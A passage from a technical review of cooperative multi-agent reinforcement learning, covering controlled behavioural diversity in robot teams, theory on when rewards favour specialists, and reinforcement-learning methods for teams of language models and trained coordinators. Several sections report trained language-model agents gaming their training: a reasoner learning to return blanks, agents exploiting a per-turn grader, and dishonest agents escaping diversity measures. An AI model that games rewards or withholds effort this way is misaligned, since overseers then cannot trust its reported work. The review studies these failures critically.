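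$$\pi_i(o) = s(o) + \frac{D^{*}}{D}\,u_i(o).$$

Here $D$ is the diversity of the individual parts before rescaling, measured by SND, and $D^{*}$ is the level the designer wants. Suppose the individual parts push one robot 1 unit to the left and the other 1 unit to the right, for a diversity of 2. If the designer wants 0.5, the method multiplies both pushes by 0.25, and the robots end up 0.5 apart. The shared part moves both robots equally, so it doesn't change the distance between them. Bettini and colleagues prove that the diversity always equals the chosen level, though in training the method uses a running estimate of $D$.

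Setting the level to 0 gives an ordinary shared network. At any other level, only the average is fixed, so the agents can behave alike in most situations and very differently in a few. The designer has to find a good level, either by training at several and comparing the results or by guessing from the task. The method requires continuous actions, such as forces and speeds, so it does not directly apply to language models, which choose from a fixed set of tokens.

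### Football, food and a narrowing gap

In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) used this method to train football teams. The players were physically identical and shared a reward for goals, plus a smaller one for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Their opponents followed hand-written rules and became stronger during training. A team's score ranges from −1, if its opponents score in every match, to 1, if the team does.

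In two-a-side games, players with a shared network often both chased the ball, and they did worse than more diverse teams once opponents appeared. When players could only push the ball, a diversity of 0.2 worked best, with poorer results at 0.1 and 0.5. Teams with separate networks and no set level of diversity beat the shared-network teams but not the best teams with controlled diversity. Bettini and colleagues suggest that the players with separate networks became too different to benefit from shared basic skills such as dribbling. In five-a-side games without kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored about 1, compared with 0.75 for the shared network. With kicking, teams with separate networks and no set level of diversity failed to learn the task.

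Some of the diverse teams learned to pass, and in some five-a-side teams one player became a goalkeeper, although neither skill was part of the reward. But the designers had forced the players to differ and had tried several levels of difference, so the players learned only which differences to have.

The best five-a-side teams of each kind then played each other 10,000 times, and the diverse team won 50.6% of the matches. Its lead may be larger than it looks, because a match without a goal in 500 steps ended in a draw. Playing so many matches makes the comparison of these two teams precise, but we can infer little from it about how teams from other training runs would do.

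In another version, the players had different bodies, from a big, slow goalkeeper to small, fast attackers. Players with a shared network had learned to infer their roles from their starting positions. When Bettini and colleagues lined the players up in random order, those with a shared network all used the same strategy, while the diverse team's players kept their roles.

The test with sparse rewards puts four agents at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. The longest corridor is three times as long as the shortest, and the agents see only their immediate surroundings. They all receive a reward when any of them eats. Only teams with a high minimum level of diversity found all four food sources. A shared network could learn several behaviours when each agent had an identifying number, but it still learned more slowly and received less reward than the most diverse teams. However,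 the solution to this game is to spread out, so forcing the agents to act differently gives them much of the solution.

The recovery test again used two linked robots of different sizes. For the first 100 training iterations, both gaps were wide enough for either robot, and the task was solved both by robots with separate networks and by robots with a shared network. At iteration 100 one gap narrowed, and both teams' success rate fell to about 50%. Over the next 600 iterations, the robots with separate networks learned to send the larger robot through the larger gap, but the robots with a shared network never did. At iteration 700 the gap widened, and both teams did well again. When it narrowed once more at iteration 900, the team with separate networks was unaffected, but the other team's success rate fell back to about 50%.

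Between iterations 700 and 900, both teams earned the same reward, but SND stayed high in the team with separate networks, which suggests that this team had kept the skill. The second disruption was the same as the first, so the test shows that the robots remembered a solution, not that they could handle a new problem.

### When the reward favours specialists

All these tasks suit a team whose members differ. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which rewards make this true in general. Each of $N$ agents divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks, and $r_{ij}$ is the effort that agent $i$ puts into task $j$. An inner rule $T_j$ turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer rule $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

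$$R = U\bigl(T_1(r_{11}, \dots, r_{N1}),\; \dots,\; T_M(r_{1M}, \dots, r_{NM})\bigr).$$

The heterogeneity gain is the highest reward agents can earn when they are free to divide their effort differently, minus the highest reward they can earn when they must all divide it the same way.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the most effort either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If each agent specializes in a different task, both tasks score 1, so the reward is 1. If both agents put $c$ into the first task and $1-c$ into the second, the tasks score $c$ and $1-c$, so the reward is at most 1/2. Letting the agents differ therefore raises the best possible reward by 1/2.

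Now suppose the score for a task is the agents' average effort on it. Two specialists give each task an average of 1/2, and so do two agents that each split their time equally. The gain from specializing is zero because only the total effort on a task matters. But if effort can't be divided and each agent has to choose a single task, identical agents leave one task undone and the team gets 0, while specialists still get 1/2.

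| Score for a task | Team's reward | Divisible effort: free to differ | Divisible effort: identical | One task each: free to differ | One task each: identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Worst task | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best effort | Average task | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Best effort | Best task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average effort | Worst task | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average effort | Average task | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

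The zeros in the last column hold only if identical agents always make the same choice. If each agent tossed a coin, they would choose different tasks half the time.

### The convexity test

The general result depends on whether a task benefits from concentrated or evenly spread effort. The inner rule is Schur-convex if moving effort from an agent that does less to one that does more, while total effort on the task stays fixed, never lowers the score. It is Schur-concave if such a move never raises the score.

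When agents can divide their effort among tasks, differences between them bring no gain if the inner rule is Schur-concave. If every agent in a plan switches to the team's average division of effort, the total effort on each task stays the same but is spread evenly among the agents, so no score falls. Identical agents can therefore match any team of specialists.

Differences between agents increase the team's reward when the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex, meaning that concentrating effort always raises the score, and the team's reward rises whenever any task's score does. The proof keeps the total effort on each task fixed and assigns it to as few agents as possible. There is no gain if the best plan for identical agents is always to put everyone on the same task, because their effort is then already fully concentrated.

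Many inner rules add up a value $g(r)$ for each agent's effort $r$, so one only has to check whether $g$ bends upward (convex) or downward (concave). Suppose $g(r) = r^2$, so that half an agent's effort is worth only a quarter as much as full effort, and the team's reward is the sum of the square roots of the two task scores. If each agent specializes in a different task, each task scores 1 and the team earns $1 + 1 = 2$. If both agents split their effort equally, each task scores $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ and the team earns $2\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.41. No other split does better if both agents use the same one.

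With the square root, a team earns less if it neglects a task. If the team's reward were the plain sum of the task scores, two identical agents could put all their effort into one task and earn 2, as much as the specialists. The rewards that reliably favour specialists therefore combine a convex inner rule with a concave outer one. Taking the worst task's score is an extreme case of a concave outer rule, but it does not meet the theorem's condition, because improving the better task adds nothing to the reward. Amir and colleagues worked out the gains for the best, average and worst rules case by case.

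### Do learners find the advantage?

The theory compares the best possible plans, which learners may not find. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams whose agents had separate networks and teams whose agents shared one, using the same rewards. In the two-agent game with divisible effort, the measured gains were 0.504 and 0.496, close to the predicted 0.5. With four agents and four tasks, they were 0.69 and 0.72, a little below the predicted 0.75.

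In a game where two agents move towards two goals, each agent's effort on a goal depends on how close the agent is to it. One version of the reward took the higher of the two agents' efforts on each goal, then used the lower of those two values. Agents with separate networks went to different goals, while agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint. The gain from using separate networks was 0.21. When the best plan was for both agents to go to the same goal, separate networks did slightly worse than a shared one, probably because they took longer to learn the same behaviour.

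In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, the largest gain again came from combining best effort with the worst task, which here meant that the chasers had to catch both escapees. Combining best effort with the average task gave a gain of 0.36, but the standard deviation over nine runs was 1.44, so this result is weak support for the prediction.

The gain comes from agents behaving differently, and separate networks are only one way to make them do so. When Amir and colleagues gave agents with a shared network a sensor for detecting each other, the gain from separate networks shrank as the sensor's range increased, because the agents could see who was near which goal and split up.

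### A search for environments that reward difference

Amir and colleagues also built a search program, HetGPS, that adjusts an environment to increase the heterogeneity gain. It runs two teams in the current environment, one whose agents have separate networks and one whose agents share a network, and calculates the difference between their returns. It then changes the environment's parameters in the direction that increases this difference, trains both teams further and repeats. The simulator has to be differentiable so that the program can calculate how a small change in a parameter would affect the returns.

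In the two-goal game, the program could adjust one parameter in the inner rule and one in the outer rule. In one version, both rules were weighted averages:

$$\sum_i \frac{e^{t x_i}}{\sum_k e^{t x_k}}\,x_i.$$

The inner rule applies this function to the agents' efforts on a task, and the outer rule applies it to the task scores. The function is the ordinary average at $t = 0$, and it approaches the largest value as $t$ increases and the smallest as $t$ decreases. Starting from 0, the search raised $t$ for the inner rule and lowered it for the outer one, as the theory recommends. It reached the same kind of reward when $t$ started with the opposite signs to those the theory recommends, moving from −5 to about 23 for the inner rule and from 5 to about −17 for the outer one.

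This is a good check that the theory carries over to agents that have to learn and move. It is less impressive as a discovery, because the search could adjust only two numbers, in families of rules the theory already covered. HetGPS could in principle adjust other features of an environment, such as how agents move, which the theory leaves out.

### Agents with different bodies and sensors

Amir and colleagues consider agents with equal abilities. In the classification by Hu and colleagues, such agents can differ only in policy, the only kind of difference that SND measures. Hu and colleagues also developed distances for the other four kinds of difference.

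The HetDPS algorithm uses a combined distance to decide which agents should share a network. It regularly measures how far apart the agents are, groups similar ones and gives each group a network. The researchers compared their algorithm with seven other approaches, ranging from full sharing to none. In one set of tasks, 15 or 30 agents had to move to landmarks of their own colour, and the measured distances closely matched the colours. In the video game StarCraft, the agents controlled different types of units in battle. HetDPS earned the highest reward or came close to it in every task.

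The StarCraft results show that agents with different abilities don't always need to behave differently. In an easier battle with three types of unit, the agents' policies became more alike. In a harder version with the same units, the measured differences between their policies closely matched the unit types. HetDPS ran at 71% of the speed of full sharing, while fully separate networks ran at 95%. The main drawback of separate networks is therefore the extra experience they need, rather than computing time.

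In *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge*, Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues (2025) argue that most test environments contain only mild differences between agents. Their benchmark, HeMAC, has three types of agent with different sensors, actions and ways of moving. Observers fly fast and see far but cannot reach targets. Quadcopters can reach targets but see only a short distance and, in the harder scenarios, run out of power. Provisioners drive along roads, recharge quadcopters and collect targets. HeMAC has 11 scenarios at three levels of difficulty.

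Dansereau and colleagues tested three standard algorithms against simple hand-written rules, under which observers circle the map and quadcopters fly to the positions the observers report. On the simplest level, two of the algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, clearly beat the rules. On the two harder levels, neither did much better than the rules, and on the hardest, MAPPO did worse than both the rules and IPPO. MAPPO's result was surprising because it uses information about the whole team during training and usually has the advantage. Sharing a network among agents of the same type did not help IPPO.

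The third algorithm, QMIX, did worst overall, but it assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, so the researchers had to pad these with filler values. The runs were also short, at 1 million steps compared with 30 million in the tag experiments, so too little training may partly explain the poor results on the harder levels.

### Specialists that may not deliver

In none of these experiments does an agent gain by doing its job badly or by misleading the others. The agents in the landmark tasks have different goals, but these do not conflict, and Dansereau and colleagues leave mixed-motive teams to future work. (The populations with mixed social preferences that McKee and colleagues trained did differ in their aims, but the designers chose those aims.)

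The measures of difference would also be poor at detecting a dishonest agent. They average over the situations that came up while the agents were acting, so an agent that behaves differently only in rare cases looks almost the same as the others. If its behavior differs from an honest agent's by a distance of 2 in one situation out of 1,000, that difference adds only 0.002 to the average distance between them.

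Unreliable workers also weaken the case for specialists. In the earlier two-task example, each task's score is the best effort any agent puts into it, and the team's score is that of its worst task. Suppose agent 1 always works but agent 2 works only with probability $q$. If they specialize, the team gets 1 when agent 2 works and 0 when it does not, for an average of $q$. If both split their effort equally, the team gets 1/2 whether or not agent 2 works, because agent 1 covers both tasks. Specializing is better only if $q$ is above 1/2. A coordinator that believes $q$ is 0.9 when it is 0.4 will choose specialists and get an average of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

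## Training language models as a team, from 2024

Language models work as a team by reading and answering one another's messages. In most early teams, a designer gave each model a role in its prompt and relied on whatever cooperative habits it already had. In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that models need to learn to collaborate, and trained an actor and a critic as a two-agent team. Since 2025, several groups have trained such teams by reinforcement learning. Their main difficulty has been credit assignment, or working out which messages helped, because a conversation usually earns a single reward at the end.

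### Answers as actions

A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can treat either each token or each complete message as an action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated with newer work, describes a 2026 formulation that treats each complete message as an action. Each agent observes its prompt and writes a response, the game ends when it reaches a turn limit, and all the agents share one reward.

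A reward of 1 tells a learner little unless it knows what reward to expect. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets this baseline by having the model answer the same question $G$ times. The advantage of answer $i$, which shows how much better it did than the others, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

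Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, but it limits how far an update can usefully move any token's probability. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

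### One reward for several agents

The simplest way to extend this to a team is to run the whole conversation several times, compare the final rewards, and give every message in a conversation the same advantage. Training then makes even the useless messages in a successful conversation more likely, much as the collector in the first section learned to move away from a resource because its partner had just picked one up.

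The comparison within the group also becomes less reliable. As *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out, conversations that begin with the same question soon diverge, so an agent faces different prompts in different runs. Suppose a planner writes good and bad plans equally often, and a good plan leads to a right answer 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. The average reward is 0.6. An agent that carries out the plan with ordinary skill scores 0.3 above average after a good plan and 0.3 below after a bad one. These differences cancel out over many runs, but they add noise to every update.

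*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reduces the problem by comparing answers only within the same agent and turn. On planning tasks, including generated Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. Gains in coding and mathematics were much smaller. As with the robots, some tasks favored one shared network and others favored a separate network for each role. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes another remedy, which rescales the advantages separately for each agent. GRPO had been unstable with several agents, and this change made training converge again.

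### MAPoRL: learning to revise in a debate

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to debate. Each agent first answers a question alone. In later turns, it reads all the earlier answers and writes a new one. A majority vote decides the team's final answer.

A frozen verifier, trained beforehand, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. An agent's reward for a message combines the verifier's score for that message with the average score of everyone's later messages:

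$$R(s_{ta}) = \frac{V(s_{ta}) + \sum_{t' > t} \gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j} V(s_{t'j})}{\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t}}.$$

Here $s_{ta}$ is agent $a$'s message in turn $t$, $V$ is the verifier's score and $A$ is the number of agents. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and one more turn follows. If a message scores 0.2 and the two agents' next messages score 0.9 and 0.7, its reward is $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$. A poor answer can therefore earn a fair reward when better ones follow, whether it helped the agents find them or they all ignored it.

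Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that the agents need to train together. In each turn, an agent can act independently for a reward of $R_{\text{ind}}$ or collaborate for a smaller reward, $R_{\text{col}}$. Once the agents have collaborated enough, each receives $R_{\text{syn}}$. With two turns and a partner that collaborates with probability $\pi$, collaborating pays if

$$\pi\,(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}) \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}.$$

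Park and colleagues say that one act of collaboration is enough in this case, but their condition fits a game that needs two. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for $R_{\text{syn}}$, $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$, the partner must collaborate at least half the time. An agent that trains with a fixed partner that collaborates less often than that will learn to work alone, but two agents that adapt to each other can both reach the higher reward.

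In the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained two agents, both starting from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and tested the trained models in groups of three. They also tested agents on a kind of question they had not been trained on. Agents trained on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, scored 67.7% on school mathematics in the first turn and 72.0% in the third. Untrained agents rose to 68.8% in the second turn, then fell to 64.0%. Agents trained on mathematics improved less on ANLI, from 48.2% to 50.7%.

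These scores are based on reference answers, so they cannot simply reflect agents that had learned to fool the verifier. Given only the question, the trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1%, about the same as the original model's 60.9%, so the agents had not learned more mathematics either. Park and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to collaborate. But each agent also sees its own earlier answers, so it may have learned mainly to revise its own work. Having a trained agent revise alone would help to separate these two explanations, but the paper's five experiments don't include this test.

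Imitation did not produce the same skill. Park and colleagues trained a model to copy the best 1,280 of 12,800 debates between untrained models, and accuracy in the third turn fell by 11.4 points.

Another experiment paired different models, Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 with Llama-3-8B. Park and colleagues report that, after training together, such pairs could do better than either model alone. They did not test a trained agent with a partner from a separate training run.

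### ReMA: one agent plans, another reasons

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead divided the work between a planner and a reasoner. The planner, which they call the meta-thinking agent, decides how to approach a problem and monitors progress. The reasoner carries out the steps and gives the final answer.

In the single-turn version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner follows it. The two agents start as copies of the same model, and training alternates between them, with one frozen while the other learns. The reasoner gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer that isn't in that format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of several answers the reasoner writes from its plan, with a penalty of 1 if the planner gives the answer itself. Wan and colleagues usually kept only questions that the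 pair answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because the agents learn little from questions they always get right or always get wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | One agent, untrained | One agent, trained | One agent trained to plan first | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.05% | 25.45% | 25.58% | 26.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.89% | 33.32% | 35.55% | 36.97% |
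| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.24% | 50.48% | 50.84% | 53.09% |

ReMA has the best average for all three models, but the leads are small and come partly from very short tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, it answered four more questions correctly than the untrained model on a 30-question competition and four more on a 40-question one. On the other five tests, its accuracy was on average 0.7 points lower.

Wan and colleagues also trained the pair to judge which of two replies to a user was better. ReMA had the best averages when some instructions appeared in both the training and test sets. When the two sets shared no instructions, ReMA still led with Llama-3.1-8B but came last among the trained methods with Qwen2.5-7B.

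In the multi-turn version, the agents take turns until the planner declares the problem solved. Both roles now use one network and differ only in their prompts. Leaving out the limit on each update, training maximizes the average over all conversations of

$$J_i = \frac{\hat A_i}{T_i}\,\bigl(r_{i,1} + r_{i,2} + \dots + r_{i,T_i}\bigr),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of turns in conversation $i$. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the current network's probability of the message in turn $t$ with its probability when the network wrote it, averaged over the message's tokens. Every turn gets the same advantage, based on the final result. Accuracy on the training questions rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average on the seven tests rose by about 5%. But the result depended heavily on the limits on turns and message length. With some settings, the agents repeated themselves endlessly or began sending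 empty messages.

A related failure appeared in a small single-turn experiment, where the planner could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or add nothing. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon learned to add nothing, which was the safest way to avoid formatting penalties. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to give more help on harder problems.

The reward could also change how the agents divided the work. In one test, Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the reasoner's answers agreed with one another, whether or not they were right. The planner began writing full solutions, often including the answer, since a reasoner given an answer tends to repeat it. The reasoner began checking those solutions, and a stock phrase about going through the solution to ensure correctness became 30 times as common. The prompts did not specify this division of labour, which resembles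 the solver and verifier pairs that other researchers had deliberately set up.

### The reasoner that returned blanks

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* examined what each agent contributed in multi-turn conversations. After training with ReMA, the reasoner often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written. In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank, the planner declared the problem solved, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the final answer.

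To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of each possible next token $w$ with and without the message. If a message changes the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%, with "no" as the only alternative, $D$ is about 0.37. A message that changes nothing scores 0.

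They compared three conditions on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Condition | Influence of the reasoner | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents | substantial | 75.0% |
| Agents trained with ReMA | much smaller than the planner's | 74.4% |
| Trained agents, with prompts against trivial replies | partly restored, below the untrained level | 75.6% |

The prompt told the reasoner never to return a blank and the planner to leave the calculation to the reasoner. The pair then scored 0.6 points higher than the untrained agents, or three more correct answers out of 500. Such small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The first two figures are also identical to those Wan and colleagues reported for a single untrained model and for single-turn ReMA, so it is unclear whether they come from multi-turn conversations. The measurements of influence are better evidence of laziness.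 In a longer training run, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

### When effort does not pay

An invented example shows how training can remove useful work. Suppose a planner gets 80% of questions right when the reasoner returns blanks and 85% when the reasoner makes an effort, but effort carries a penalty of 0.10. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is $0.85 - 0.10 = 0.75$ with effort and 0.80 with blanks. The reasoner therefore learns to return blanks, and the team's accuracy falls by five percentage points.

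Effort is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.05. Even with no penalty, the advantage is hard to detect. Estimating a five-point difference with a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 460 conversations of each kind.

The reasoner's lack of effort is a fault only if the penalty is a side effect of the training method, because the team then loses accuracy without gaining anything. If the penalty reflects the actual burden of the extra computation, the team is better off without the effort.

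*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* attributes the blanks and copied summaries to a side effect of dividing by $T_i$, the number of turns, in ReMA's objective. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn counts for 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second, so training reinforces the shorter conversation's messages three times as strongly, other things being equal. Blanks and copied summaries make conversations shorter, and the conversations that contained them did have fewer turns in the first 20 training steps.

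This explanation works only for right answers. The paper claims that a short failed conversation is penalized less than a long one, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger. The objective therefore favours short conversations among successes and long ones among failures, and the theory alone does not show which effect is stronger.

### Rewarding influence

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by $T_i$ and adds two further signals to each message's advantage:

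$$A^{\text{step}} = \tilde A + 0.1\,\tilde C + 0.1\,\tilde R.$$

The three terms are rescaled versions of the usual advantage, the message's influence and a reward for restarting. Influence now means how much a message raises the probability of the message that followed it. If that probability is 0.6 with the message and 0.2 without it, the influence is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would penalize influence, but this is probably a misprint. The method averages influence over messages with similar meanings from different conversations, so that the score depends less on exact wording.

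The restart signal is for longer conversations, where a reasoner's own early mistakes can mislead it. The reasoner may discard its earlier replies and begin again. It earns 1 if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if hiding them does the opposite. The model rarely restarted on its own, so the researchers first trained it on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

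With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training. In the "ELLIPSE" problem, the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoner found both pairs and calculated 1,260. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps of training, but Dr. MAMR's did not. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | One agent trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
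|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70% | 42.62% | 48.07% |
| 7 billion | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

The comparison with the single agent is more informative than the one with ReMA, because four of the seven scores behind ReMA's average at 7 billion parameters match Wan and colleagues' single-turn results. Those results came from a version that used two separate networks and a different set of training questions.

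The researchers removed the parts of Dr. MAMR one at a time and reported scores on four of the tests. The full method beat the single agent by an average of 3.8 points. Removing restarts reduced the lead to 0.9 points. Removing the influence signal, or putting back the division by $T_i$, made the team do worse than the single agent. The result for $T_i$ supports the researchers' suspicion about the objective better than their theory does. But restarting accounts for much of the final lead, and a single agent might also benefit from learning to discard its mistakes. The comparison also does not control for computation.

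Rewarding influence can also reward wasted effort and mistakes. In the invented example, an influence bonus of 0.06 would again make effort the choice with the higher reward, since $0.75 + 0.06$ is more than 0.80, even if the effort was not justified. A confident mistake can influence the next message as much as a correct step. The small weight of 0.1 and the reward for right answers limit these problems but do not remove them.

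When a separate model graded each turn, training collapsed after 30 steps. The researchers attribute the collapse to the agents exploiting the grader.

### MAGRPO and teams that act separately

MAGRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the group baseline to agents with separate policies. It samples a group of responses, calculates the joint reward for each, and updates every agent according to how far that reward is above or below the group's average. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as an older method by Peshkin and colleagues, now applied to language models.

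Training is centralized, because the agents' updates depend on their joint results. Once trained, each agent acts on its own prompt without a central controller. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) contrasts MAGRPO, tested on collaborative writing and coding, with MAPoRL, which trains agents to discuss an answer. MAPoRL gives each message its own reward based on a verifier's scores, whereas MAGRPO gives all the agents the same reward. MAGRPO therefore needs no model to judge individual messages, but an agent that contributes nothing gets the same reward as the others.

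Agents with separate policies can start from the same model. In 2026, *MAS-OPD* adapted MAGRPO for a comparison, starting each role as a copy of one model and then training it separately. The roles can learn different behavior this way, but they start with the same knowledge and probably many of the same weaknesses.

According to *History Matters* (2026), information about the whole team is useful in training decentralized agents, because each agent sees only part of the conversation and the reward may come many turns later. The paper also notes that MAGRPO and the related method CoLLM improve what the agents write under a fixed protocol, which specifies who takes part and how to combine the results.

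A fixed protocol gives an agent little practice with unfamiliar partners. The cooks in Overcooked failed with unfamiliar partners because they had learned conventions that only their training partners shared. A common language helps language models work together, but they can still come to depend on a partner's habits. A reasoner that returns blanks does little harm when the planner solves everything itself, but it would be useless to a planner that relies on it for the calculations. The reported tests of ReMA and Dr. MAMR use pairs that trained together. Swapping in a planner from a separate training run would show how well the reasoner works with a different partner.

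## Training a coordinator to direct other language models, from 2025

In ReMA, the planner and the reasoner always worked as a pair, in an order the designers had fixed. Since 2025, researchers have also trained coordinators that decide which workers to use. In the more ambitious systems, the coordinator also decides how many workers to create and what to ask each one to do. The workers are usually frozen language models, so only the coordinator learns.

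### What a coordinator can do

The coordinator that Lu and colleagues trained chose a model for each school mathematics question but did not write any instructions. A coordinator that breaks up larger tasks has to do both. In *AORCHESTRA* (2026), Ruan, Xu and colleagues describe its choices at each step as

$$a_t \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{env}} \cup \{\text{Delegate}(\Phi),\ \text{Finish}(y)\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{env}}$ contains the actions the coordinator can take itself, such as searching the web or running a program. Delegate hands a subtask to a worker, and Finish ends the job with the answer $y$. In AOrchestra, the paper's own system, the coordinator can only delegate or finish.

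A delegation $\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$ has four parts: an instruction, the background information the worker needs, the tools it may use and the model that acts as the worker. For example, the instruction might be to find the year a company was founded, with the company's registered name as background, web search as the tool and a cheap model as the worker. The worker receives only the instruction and the background, and it returns a short result with any files or error messages.

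The coordinator tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}\bigr],$$

where the cost may count tokens, tool calls, time or money. Suppose the coordinator succeeds 70% of the time at a cost of 10 when it works alone, and 65% of the time at a cost of 3 when it delegates. With $\lambda = 0.01$, working alone is worth 0.60 and delegating 0.62. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the figures are 0.65 and 0.635, so the coordinator should work alone. The designer sets $\lambda$, and with it how much accuracy the coordinator should give up to save money.

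### Why the workers usually stay frozen

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a Moonshot AI language model, gives two reasons for freezing the workers. A shared reward does not show which workers did their jobs, and training is less stable when the workers change while the coordinator learns to use them. A further, practical reason is that outsiders can rent many of the best commercial models but cannot retrain them.

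Freezing the workers solves only part of the credit problem. A coordinator may make dozens of decisions before it gets a single reward. *COLLATOR* (2026), another paper on training coordinators, points out that rewards from running the task do not show what each decision contributed.

Freezing the workers also limits what the team can learn. A worker that misreads a certain kind of instruction will keep misreading it, and the coordinator can only rephrase the instruction or choose another worker. A frozen worker may refuse a request because of its earlier training, but it cannot learn to turn down jobs that it usually fails. It also cannot become a specialist through practice. Two copies of the same model may act as a historian and a programmer because their instructions differ, but their underlying skills are the same.

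### Puppeteer: learning who acts next

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a coordinator with a narrower job in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*. Their system, Puppeteer, has a fixed set of workers. Each worker combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as criticizing or summarizing, and some also have a tool. The coordinator reads the task and the work so far, then picks the next worker or ends the task. The system can follow several lines of work at once and combines their answers by majority vote.

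The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the choices in a completed task more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} r - \lambda C_t & \text{at the last step,} \\ \gamma R_{t+1} - \lambda C_t & \text{before it,} \end{cases} \qquad C_t = F\log\!\left(1 + \frac{t}{\varphi}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the score for the answer, from 0 to 1, $F$ reflects the computation used and $\varphi$ is the maximum number of steps. Dang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If $F$ is 1 and $\varphi$ is 4, and we ignore the discount, the reward for a right answer is about 0.94 after two steps and 0.81 after four. The fourth step lowers the reward by 0.07, so it is worth taking only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than seven percentage points.

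The table shows average scores on four tests, which cover arithmetic with large numbers, exam questions, software development and writing sentences from unrelated concepts.

| Workers | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 50.7 | 61.5 |
| Mixed small models | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Mixed large models | 68.9 | 77.3 |

Training helped a good deal in two of the three cases. With Llama-3.1-8B workers, Puppeteer scored below AFlow before training and well above it afterward. AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow, scored 53.6 with the same model. With mixed small models, the coordinator gained only half a point, and its scores on arithmetic and software fell. Most of that team's performance came from the workers and tools that Dang and colleagues had given it.

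The coordinator also learned to save computation. With large models it ended tasks sooner, and with small ones it took about as many steps but chose workers that used less computation. The reward encourages both behaviors because it includes a penalty for computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of work up to May 2026, found no method that explicitly trained a coordinator when to stop. Puppeteer seems to be a counterexample, since stopping is one of the coordinator's actions and every further step lowers its reward.

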